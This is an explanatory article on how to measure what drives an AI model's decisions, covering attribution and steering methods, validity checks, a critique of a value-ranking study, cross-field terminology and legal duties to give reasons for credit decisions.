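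Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of a choice between two named values or two conflicting sources. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary note on "harm pressure" in multiple-choice questions, which may be the nearest case. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) recorded which neurons were most active on 54 moral prompts. Neurons with ethics-related labels made up about 5% of those recorded. The highest-ranked of these was typically third in trolley problems, where the model must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth in broader moral questions and role-play. The researchers changed none of these neurons, so the rankings don't show which ones affected the model's answers. They also warn that a small share of labelled neurons doesn't mean ethics plays a small role.

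### Objections and replies

Steering can damage a model's other abilities. Han and colleagues limited the steering strength so that scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than five points. This limit guards against broad damage but not against specific side effects, such as greater obedience. An investigator can look for side effects by testing several strengths and including questions that the steering direction shouldn't affect.

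Another objection is that altered activations may be unlike any that a real prompt produces. Laubrock joined the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus model to the remaining layers of the base model. The hybrid had a d′ of −0.50 on textbook summaries, worse than either the fine-tuned model (−0.04) or the base model (0.43). Similar hybrids performed normally on factual statements, so joining the models doesn't always disrupt performance. But the hybrids were good at judging those statements, and small disturbances may matter more when a model is close to guessing.

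Even when both runs use the same model, swapping activations between them can combine activations that never occur together. Investigators can reduce this risk by using prompts that differ only in the factor being tested. Laubrock reports how often steered activations stay within the range that real texts produce. Even a realistic change may affect the answer through a different mechanism than the investigator intended.

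Feature labels can also be wrong, because people or other models write them, often from examples of text that activates the feature. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", although many features looked as if they meant "say 'during'". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before measuring the effects of any changes, to avoid fitting the labels to the results. *ADAG* scores its labels automatically, which makes the process more consistent but doesn't guarantee that a label is right.

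An investigator can measure a component's influence without knowing what it represents. If suppressing a group of features lowers the probability that the system chooses treatment B by 20 percentage points, that result holds whatever the group is called. To label the group "patient safety", the hospital would need to show that the features respond to safety in new cases, and that suppressing them has little effect when the treatments are equally safe.

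## Checking whether a measurement can be trusted

A regression produces a list of weights even if the assistant chose every answer at random. The hospital therefore needs to test whether the weights reflect what drove the assistant's choices. Seven checks catch the most common faults.

| Check | What the hospital does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Fits weights to some cases and predicts the rest | Predictions barely beat guessing the more common recommendation |
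| Irrelevant factor | Adds a detail that shouldn't matter | The detail gets a clear weight |
| Reordering and rewording | Swaps the options and rephrases the case | The weights or the ranking change |
| Repeated runs | Sends the same prompt again | Recommendations change about as often as when a factor changes |
| Planted weights | Gives a model known priorities and measures them | The measurement returns different priorities |
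| Intervention | Changes the factor that seems to drive the choice | The choice stays the same |
| Agreement | Measures the same thing another way | The results conflict |

### Held-out prediction

Suppose the assistant recommends B in 70% of cases. Always predicting B would be right 70% of the time, so a fitted model with 75% accuracy is only slightly better. The test cases also have to be new. If the hospital writes five versions of each case and splits the versions at random, most test cases will have a near-copy among the cases used for fitting, and the accuracy will look too high. All versions of a case should go into either the fitting set or the test set.

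A measurement that predicts behavior well in one format may not do so in another. Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings that predicted other choices but not the quality of the models' writing. Other changes to the prompt did affect writing quality. Judges preferred the text 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and 40.5% of the time when success would fund something harmful.

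*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared 15 standard tests of economic preferences with three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict what language models did in the games, but a model fitted to one game helped predict their choices in the others.

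### An irrelevant factor

The hospital could include the last digit of the patient's file number as a control, meaning a factor that should not affect the decision. If safety gets a weight of 1.2 and the digit gets 0.4, a weight of 0.3 for cost means very little. Several controls are better than one, because a single control can get a small weight by luck. If a control's weight shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows, the weight was noise. If it doesn't, the assistant may be responding to something it should ignore.

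Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found a case of the second kind. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action and the number of grammatical errors varied independently. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05, but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a sentence about abandoning children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water, though both were grammatical. The closed models didn't confuse morality with grammar, but some, including GPT-5.4 nano, rated objects as cheaper when the sentence described a harmful act.

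### Reordering and rewording

Investigators usually present each pair of options in both orders and average the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this can make a broken measurement look like evidence that a model is neutral. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with the options in one order and all 20 with the order reversed. Averaged over both orders, it chose each option 50% of the time, the same result as for a model that found the options equally good.

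They tested nine models on 18 dilemmas and counted a dilemma as locked if the model mostly gave the same letter in both orders. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas through a subscription command-line tool, 39% through the ordinary programming interface, and 22% with reasoning enabled. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning enabled. An indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, so the hospital should report its own figure beside the average and compare it with a similar chance baseline.

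A measurement can survive rewording and still fail reordering. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how users' opinions shift a model's answers to individual questions. It correlates the results from two answer orders and converts the correlation r into a reliability:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

The study compares models only when the median reliability is at least 0.5 (equivalent to r = 1/3). For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, one version of the measure had a reliability of 0.92 across two wordings of the opinion but −0.01 across answer orders. The same measure was much more reliable across orders on the log-odds scale, so whether a result passes can depend on the scale.

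Rewording the questions can also remove a study's main finding. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic views appeared to shift by 2.125 points between languages with the official wording, but by −0.031 with paraphrased questions. Four of the five models shifted in the opposite direction when the questions were paraphrased, compared with only one under the official wording.

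Reworded survey questions also need checking. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received a survey question without its answer options, misread it, and wrote five versions that did not fit the original options. The researchers now include the options in the request and ask a model whether the options still make sense with each new version.

### Repeated runs

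If two runs of the same prompt give different recommendations 12% of the time, and two runs that differ only in the trial's date do so 14% of the time, the date probably had almost no influence.

Results from repeated runs should be compared answer by answer, because totals can hide changes. If a model switches from security to tradition in one scenario and from tradition to security in another, the totals stay the same. A chi-squared test on the totals also assumes independent samples, and answers to the same scenarios are not independent. Huang and colleagues used this test in their study of requests for advice from Reddit to compare how often four models chose each value at three temperatures. The chi-squared statistics were between 1.1 and 5.9, while independent samples from the same distribution would average 18. They were so low because the models answered the same scenarios each time.

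### Planted weights

Plunkett and colleagues gave models random preferences and recovered them from the models' choices, which is the most direct evidence that a regression can recover known weights. The hospital can run a cheaper version without any AI model. It picks weights, such as 0.50 for a trial's design and 1.19 for the journal's name, applies the logistic formula to its own test cases, and runs its regression on the simulated decisions. If every trial in those cases comes from a journal, a regression that penalises large weights will return about 0.85 for each. The hospital would then know, before paying to run the assistant, that its cases can't separate the two factors.

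A simulated judge follows the formula exactly, so passing this test doesn't show that the assistant follows it too. Abels and colleagues assigned language models 24 personas that gave different priorities to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The estimated priorities broadly matched the assigned ones, but differed for some priorities, models and games. A mismatch is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the measurement failed or that the model didn't act as instructed.

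*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a test for methods that trace an answer to words or documents. Researchers train a model on data in which a particular word reveals the answer. After confirming that the model relies on that word, they check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top.

### Intervention on the supposed driver

If a measurement shows that safety is the main driver, making the two treatments equally safe should change some recommendations, and it should change more of them than making the treatments equal on a minor factor. Freedman and Toni compared stated factors with fitted ones in this way. Here too, the hospital needs a control edit, such as deleting an unimportant passage of the same length.

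Cho and colleagues reversed the direction inside the network that represented morality. The models' ratings of grammar and price then became more accurate, and their ratings of unrelated attributes, such as the size of animals, did not change. The moral content had therefore been interfering with the ratings of grammar and price. The researchers reversed the direction because removing it had not worked reliably in preliminary tests, but reversal is a stronger change and may have had other effects.

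### The disagreement problem

Agreement between two methods is reassuring if they could have disagreed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, examined how often explanations of the same prediction conflict. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such conflicts. The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions into six measures. The simplest compares two methods' lists of the k most important features:

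feature agreement = number of features on both lists / k.

The other five also consider the order of the features, the direction of their effects, or both.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on classifiers of tables, text and images. For news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that scored whole regions and 0.001 between two that scored single pixels. Agreement on lists of top features was higher for a set of criminal records, but those records had only seven features and each list contained five. Any two lists had to share at least three features, so the agreement score could not fall below 0.6.

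In a separate survey, 14 participants said they encountered the problem at work. Seven followed a personal rule, such as using their favourite method, five had no way to resolve it, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate.

Many conflicts arise because the methods answer different questions. In the hospital's prompt, the removal scores of the guideline and the letters were equal in size, while their Shapley values made the guideline look far more important. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking several things before reporting a conflict:

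1. Both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units.
2. They treat an absent feature in the same way and start from the same baseline.
3. Neither result is just a rough estimate that would change with more runs.

*GRANITE* (2026) builds on a similar idea, tracing conflicts between methods to differences in how they hide features and handle interactions. It then looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree.

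Other conflicts reflect real differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models on cases where both made the same prediction. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the models' three most important features differed by at least one. An audit could therefore find that sex influenced one model's decision but not another's, even when the decisions were the same. The hospital's assistant and the regression that imitates it could differ in the same way.

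The choice of explanation method can also reverse a comparison between models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) measured how much the highlighted areas of chest X-rays overlapped before and after further training. The network InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 with one method (0.777 to 0.699) but less stable with another (0.643 to 0.690).

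*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make the models easier to explain, but agreement produced by training is much weaker evidence that the explanations are right. Methods can also agree because they share a fault. Sarpong and Commey recommend replacing the model's parameters with random numbers to see whether the explanation changes. Guided backpropagation, a well-known method, fails this test, so its explanations partly describe the input rather than the model.

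There may sometimes be no single set of preferences for the methods to agree on. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person willing to swap the items. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single scale of value could reproduce them.

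### The Authority Stack study

Lee's Authority Stack study, from April 2026, appears to be the only one that ranks values, evidence types and source classes for the same models. Lee combined each layer's 45 pairs of categories with seven professional domains, three levels of severity and three timeframes, and ran five variants of each combination:

45 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 14,175 choices per layer.

Three layers and eight models make 340,200 choices, and another 25,920 for the consistency checks bring the total to 366,120. Each prompt described the conditions and told the model to write a dilemma that fitted them, then choose one side. A category's win rate is the share of its choices that it won. These categories had the highest win rates:

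| Model | Value | Evidence type | Source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Universalism (92.2%) | Lived experience (77.0%) | Directly affected people (85.2%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Universalism (93.9%) | Signs and patterns (72.4%) | International body (87.0%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Universalism (95.1%) | Signs and patterns (72.9%) | Government regulator (81.2%) |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Universalism (93.6%) | Signs and patterns (71.2%) | Government regulator (84.3%) |
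| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Security (89.8%) | Signs and patterns (74.5%) | Government regulator (78.9%) |
| GPT-5 Nano | Security (97.0%) | Systematic synthesis (96.9%) | Government regulator (94.6%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Security (88.9%) | Controlled experiment (87.1%) | Government regulator (85.6%) |
| Mimo V2 Flash | Security (89.7%) | Controlled experiment (77.6%) | Government regulator (82.2%) |

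Universalism and security each came first in four of the eight models. Lee writes that government regulators came first in seven, but the published results show six, because DeepSeek V3.2 narrowly preferred international bodies. All eight models put popular consensus last among evidence types and anonymous crowds last among sources.

Lee also reports how consistent the value choices were. All five variants of a dilemma produced the same choice in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. At least three of the five agreed in every case. When Lee sent identical prompts again, 91.7% to 98.6% of choices stayed the same. Lee ran these checks only for values, in four of the seven domains.

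### Rereading the consistency figures

The 100% figure is uninformative because when a model chooses between two options five times, at least three choices must agree, even if it chooses at random. Lee nevertheless cites the figure as confirmation that models have "genuine, measurable preferences".

The figures for full agreement sound worse than they are. If a model picks its preferred value with probability p in every variant, all five choices agree with probability

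p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵.

For p = 0.9, full agreement is expected in 59% of cases. A steady preference of 89% to 93% would produce the whole reported range. A model that was certain about 60% of its dilemmas and indifferent about the other 40% would also fall within that range, agreeing fully in 62.5% of cases. Lee finds almost perfect agreement for some pairs and the least for pairs such as security and universalism, so a mixture is more likely than a uniform 90%. The results for each pair would show which pattern is correct, and would be more useful to the hospital than one overall score.

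Lee measures the strength of each model's ranking by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is value i's share of all wins. Lee gives the maximum as log₂ 10, or 3.32, which means no ranking at all. The models scored between 3.07 and 3.16, or 92% to 95% of the maximum, so they seem to have hardly any ranking.

But the minimum is far above zero. Under a perfectly strict ranking, the top value wins all nine of its pairings, the next wins eight, and so on down to zero. Their shares of the 45 wins are 9/45, 8/45 and so on, which gives

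H = log₂ 45 − (1/45) · Σ k log₂ k = 5.49 − 2.53 = 2.96,

where k runs from 1 to 9. The score can therefore only fall between 2.96 and 3.32, and the models are 44% to 69% of the way from no ranking to a strict one. A model that followed a strict ranking 90% of the time in every pair would score 3.11. Small differences also matter more than they seem to. Entropy fell by 0.027 to 0.069 in defence scenarios, which is 7% to 19% of the possible range.

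The retest figures mostly show that the models are deterministic, because Lee set the temperature to zero, which removes almost all random variation from sampling. Lee then concluded that the instability comes mainly from how the dilemma is framed, not from random noise, but a hospital that runs its assistant at a higher temperature could see much more noise. The timing of the retests is also unclear. Lee reports retesting after three to four weeks, but first ran Gemma and Qwen on 9 and 10 April and describes the results as a snapshot that ended on 10 April.

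Lee's comparison of the two kinds of consistency also mixes scales, because five choices have to agree in one case and only two in the other. For any two of the five variants, agreement was between 74% and 88%, much closer to the retest figures. A gap remains, though. If two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability d, and runs are independent, then five runs should all agree at least

1 − 2.5d + 1.25d²

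of the time. Even for the highest reported d, 8.3%, this is 80%, well above the 57.4% to 69.2% that Lee found. The variants therefore did change some choices, beyond what rerunning the same prompt would explain.

### Self-written dilemmas and missing checks

Each model wrote a new story every time, so it is harder to establish what changed between variants. One story might involve a minor theft and the next a threat to a whole town. A model that chose differently in the two might be responding sensibly to the facts, not necessarily to the framing. Lee's companion paper also uses the abbreviation PCS for a different score, based on how five stakeholders' perspectives change the choice, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

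The stories also make it hard to compare models. If Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to write dilemmas with a vivid patient account and a weak statistical study, it could choose lived experience more often than other models without giving it more weight. Lee acknowledges that the models did not face identical dilemmas and may write stories that suit their own preferences. Lee defends the design by arguing that dilemmas written in advance might make one side more sympathetic, and that requiring five stories partly addresses the problem. But five stories with the same slant would still favour the same side. Having every model choose in dilemmas written by every other model would separate the effect of the writer from that of the chooser.

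Outsiders can't do this with the original material because the AI Integrity Organization does not release the scenario texts or scoring algorithms, although Lee describes the structure of the prompts. Lee lists other limitations, including that the sample of models is small and that forced choices can be used to rank priorities but not to measure their strength.

The study doesn't check its measurements with an irrelevant factor, planted priorities or an intervention on a supposed driver. Lee plans to test predictions of free-form answers in early 2027, with a target of more than 65% accuracy on held-out scenarios. Lee balanced the order of the options but doesn't report how often models gave the same letter regardless of content. With balanced order, choices based on position would split evenly between the options, so extreme win rates limit how many there can be. Position can explain at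 most 6% of GPT-5 Nano's choices involving security, but the share could be much higher in pairs with win rates near 50%.

### Which results survive

The lowest rankings are the most secure. Popular consensus won no more than 10.6% of its choices in any model, and anonymous crowds no more than 9.6%. A slant in the stories could produce such low figures by itself only if it were very strong and universal. The high rank of government sources also has independent support, because Schuster and colleagues found it in 13 other models by changing the source label while keeping the claim the same.

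The even split between universalism and security is a much weaker result. The two values are less than five points apart in four of the models, and they form one of the least consistent pairs. A win rate also averages over comparisons with nine other values, so the value with the higher average may still lose when the two are compared directly. Lee doesn't publish results for those direct comparisons.

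The differences in evidence preferences are large enough to justify a proper test. A hospital choosing between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano has reason to check whether one gives more weight to patients' accounts and the other to systematic reviews. It should give both models the same cases, written by its own clinicians, and change only the kind of evidence.

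## Agreeing on terms and units across research fields

Two teams can study the same assistant, pass every check and still publish figures that nobody can compare, because each team uses the words and units of its own field. At least seven fields study what drives decisions:

| Field | Word for what drove a decision | What it varies | Usual unit | One case or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment research | Cue weight | Cues across a series of cases | Regression weight | Many |
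| Economics and marketing | Part-worth (the worth of one attribute level), marginal effect | Attributes of invented options | Log-odds, percentage points or money | Many |
| Psychology of values | Value priority | Questionnaire items or conflicts between values | Rating, rank or win rate | Many |
| Explainable machine learning | Feature importance, attribution | Parts of the input | Share of a change in the model's score | Usually one |
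| Interpretability | Causal effect, component attribution | Activity inside the network | Share of an output restored | One, or an average over prompts |
| Retrieval research | Attribution, citation | Documents in the prompt | Change in probability, or share of statements with support | Usually one |
| Law | Principal reason, main element | Often nothing | None, only a short list in words | One |

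The hospital's trial fits most of these rows, and specialists from four fields could describe the document differently and all be right. A judgment researcher would report a weight of 1.69. A researcher in explainable machine learning would report a Shapley value of 0.33, and a retrieval researcher would report a removal score of 0.40. A lawyer would write "clinical trial" on a list.

### Converting one weight

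The logistic formula connects several of these units. Suppose the assistant gives safety a weight of 1.2 per level, and treatment B becomes one level safer. If the probability of choosing B was 50%, it rises to 77%, but if it was already 95%, it rises only to 98.4%. Two teams measuring the same weight would therefore report effects of 27 and 3 percentage points.

| Unit | Starting at 50% | Starting at 95% |
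|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Odds multiply by | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Elo points | about 210 | about 210 |
| Percentage points | 27 | 3 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.152 | 0.017 |

Converting percentage points back into a weight requires the starting probability. A rise of 3.4 points means a weight of 1.2 if the choice started at 95%, but only 0.14 if it started at 50%. Averages are even harder to convert. If a marketing study had equal numbers of cases starting at 50% and 95%, a weight of 1.2 would produce an average rise of 15 points, although the actual rises would be about 27 points and 3.4 points.

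Log-odds avoid this problem, but they are comparable between models only if the models' choices are equally noisy. Converting a weight into money also requires the weight of price, as in the hotel study. Some results can't be converted at all, because they don't show how far a factor moved any choice. Examples are a ranking that puts safety third among ten values and a lender's list of the principal reasons for a decision.

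### Three words with several meanings

In research on preferences, importance is often something people report. Chen and colleagues, in their study of ratings of AI responses, used survey items that began "It is important that an AI language model...". They also calculated a relative version, which describes "which attributes a participant considers relatively more important":

relative importance = (rating − the person's average rating) / the person's standard deviation.

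A rating of 80 out of 100 could therefore be someone's highest priority or their lowest. Of the 1,396 participants, 33 rated all seven attributes identically and had no relative priorities.

In explainable machine learning, "importance" means a number calculated from a model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write that an attribution "assigns an importance value to each feature". A patient might rate cost as very important even if its calculated importance in an AI assistant's recommendation is zero.

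"Attribution" has at least three meanings. Sarpong and Commey use it for the problem of "decomposing a single prediction into per-feature contributions", which excludes training documents. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also includes data attribution, which "analyzes how training data shape model behavior during training". In retrieval research, the word often means citing a page that supports a statement, whether or not the model used that page. A hospital that asks a supplier for "attribution" could receive Shapley values, a list of training documents or footnotes.

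"Faithfulness" causes the most trouble, because people use it to judge whether an explanation is right. Herrewijnen and colleagues define it as how far an explanation "accurately reflects the model's underlying decision process", while Shanklin and colleagues define it as how far the explanation "accurately represents the model's behavior for a particular input". These definitions differ because an explanation could predict every change in the assistant's behaviour and still describe the wrong process.

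Researchers who agree to judge explanations by behaviour still use conflicting tests. Sufficiency asks how much of the original probability survives when only the named passage remains. Comprehensiveness asks how much disappears when someone deletes that passage. Suppose a prompt contains two copies of the trial and the patients' letters, and the assistant recommends B with probability 0.80:

| Explanation names | Only this remains | Everything else remains |
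|---|---|---|
| One copy of the trial | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| The letters | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The trial explanation scores higher on sufficiency because one copy of the trial nearly reproduces the recommendation on its own, and the letters do not. The letters explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness because deleting the letters lowers the probability by 5 points, while deleting one copy of the trial changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks numerical predictions, can give opposite rankings of the same two explanations.

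*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of changing the input, and adds the condition that training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind. Under this definition, an accurate result from a deletion test would not count as evidence of faithfulness if the model had never trained on prompts with missing passages.

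### Attempts at agreement

Social scientists have long measured things that people define differently, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI systems is the same kind of task, and adapt a framework from political science with four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. In the hospital, this could be "the evidence drove the decision".
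2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "the probability of B changes when the trial is absent".
3. The measurement instruments are the prompts, scoring rules and software.
4. The measurements are the results, such as 40 percentage points.

Two teams with different results can then work out whether they disagree about the definition or the measurement method. Doctors and patients can help choose the definition without understanding the software. Wallach and colleagues say machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

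They also list seven kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. Several resemble the checks described earlier, such as comparing a result with another measure of the same thing. Consequential validity differs because it concerns the effects of using the measurement. If hospitals ranked assistants by the weight they gave to trials, suppliers might train for a higher weight even when patients' accounts should matter more.

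The framework provides a procedure for reaching definitions but doesn't supply any. Shanklin and colleagues drew on the same tradition in November 2026 to examine faithfulness. They rewrote eight existing tests as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the tests conflict because the term "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. If the hospital's explanation is "the trial", it could mean that the recommendation depends on the trial or that the trial alone would be enough to produce it. Their analysis covers feature scores and selected passages, so it doesn't establish how to judge reasons written in prose.

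Zhang and colleagues propose unifying attribution to inputs, training data and network components. Researchers developed these methods separately, but the three share techniques. An investigator can delete a document from a prompt, retrain a model without a document, or switch off some neurons, then measure how the output changes. Shapley values also exist for all three. Comparing the fields shows which methods each could borrow from the others. For example, researchers have used second derivatives to study inputs and training data, but Zhang and colleagues list no such method for network components.

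Scores aren't interchangeable just because they come from the same technique. If deleting the trial lowers the probability of B by 40 points, and suppressing the neurons that carry its result lowers it by 30, the two effects can't be added to get 70 points, because the neurons are part of how the trial has its effect. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the three fields will keep benefiting from developing separately, since each has its own purposes and comparisons.

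Standards bodies have defined some of the broader terms. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) describes explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, links explainability to the mechanisms behind a system's operation and interpretability to the meaning of its output. Researchers who study mechanisms inside networks call their field interpretability, but it fits NIST's description of explainability. Neither the ISO nor the NIST definitions specify how to measure a factor's importance.

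Lee offers a shared vocabulary for values, evidence and sources but gives some existing words new meanings. "Hallucination" normally means producing false content, but Lee uses "integrity hallucination" to mean giving different value judgments in dilemmas with the same structure. The new term covers random variation, sensitivity to framing and the lack of any stable preference. Lee's separate scores for repeated prompts and rewritten dilemmas are more informative than the label.

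### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The comment adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that saying the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

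A principal reason is therefore an attribution for one decision, without a size. The CFPB doesn't require any single method for choosing the reasons, but gives two examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
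|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Share of available credit in use | 25 | 40 | 42 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, this applicant falls short by 10 points on credit history and 15 on credit use, so credit use is the larger shortfall. Compared with everyone, the shortfalls are 25 and 17, which puts credit history first. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing applicants with people near the pass mark, because applicants should learn from the notice why they didn't qualify and what to improve.

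They also examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, which uses a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

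Changing one factor at a time isn't always the better method. If either problem alone were enough to trigger the whole penalty, correcting just one would change nothing, so this method would identify neither as a cause. The law doesn't specify which method to use.

The duty to give reasons is still in force in December 2026, although the rules around it have changed. The CFPB said in 2022 that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the law and the official interpretation did not change. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", which covered practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. The rule left the notice requirements in place. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback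 of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged the changes in court on 29 October.

One of the European Union's two relevant rights, Article 86 of the AI Act, lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include judging creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. But the EU has postponed the main obligations for this and other listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

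SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. It is therefore unclear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

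The other right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check, that handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is a measure of influence. The hospital's patient might not have this right, because a doctor makes the final decision.

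### The case against a single vocabulary

Some researchers doubt that one set of measures could serve every purpose. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) finds no consensus on which properties of explanations matter most, and notes that many researchers want to adapt them to the use and the audience. In the lending example, Shapley values suit a lender that wants to divide responsibility for a score, while changing one factor at a time is often more useful to an applicant who wants to qualify. But the measures still need different names, because if the lists they produce are both titled "most important factors", the applicant can't tell which question the lender answered.

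Lists of values are also open to dispute. Lee defends using Schwartz's ten values partly by citing tests in over 80 countries. Those tests are good evidence that people in many places organise the values in similar ways, but they don't show that the list covers everything relevant to a particular decision. Where families usually make medical decisions together, a hospital might want a separate category for the family's wishes. Wallach and colleagues warn that choosing some categories gives others less attention. A standard could avoid imposing one list by requiring investigators to publish theirs, with definitions and examples.

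Early standards can also preserve assumptions that stop being true. The CFPB's two example methods assume that each factor has its own score, as it does on a traditional scorecard. A neural network may produce only a total score, so the lender has to choose an attribution method before it can use either example. The CFPB accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either example, but the two examples can give different results.

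Wallach and colleagues also answer the objection that current evaluations work well enough. They argue that people now use AI systems in too many settings for current evaluations to be enough, and that a standard process would make it easier to see when results are comparable. Standardising what investigators report is also less risky than standardising what they measure, because investigators can add a line to a reporting form when they find a new problem without making earlier measurements wrong.

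### A minimum report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for feature attribution has ten items, including the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature and the random seeds. Some items apply only to particular mathematical methods, and they describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. A shorter form could work in all seven fields. This is how the hospital and a lender might fill it in:

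| Item | Hospital: influence of the trial | Lender: reasons for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Factor list | Guideline, trial, letters, document order and length | Credit history, credit use, late payments, recent applications |
| What was varied | Deleted the trial and kept the other documents; 1,000 runs of each version | Replaced one factor at a time and kept the rest |
| Unit | Percentage points: B fell from 70% to 30% | Log-odds of default: 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 |
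| Baseline | The same prompt without the trial | Typical values for applicants just above the pass mark |
| Scope | One patient's case, one model version, temperature 1 | One application, one version of the scoring model |
| Checks passed | Repeated runs and a control deletion; reordering not tested | Repeated calculation; combinations of factors not tested |

The unit line should include the starting and final values so readers can convert the result. The last line should name the checks that failed or that nobody ran, because listing only the successes could make a weak measurement look thorough.

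For Anthropic's studies of the values in Claude's conversations, the entry under what was varied would be "none", so readers would see immediately that the studies did not measure influence. A lender that picked its reasons by comparing the applicant's points with an average would also have to write "none".
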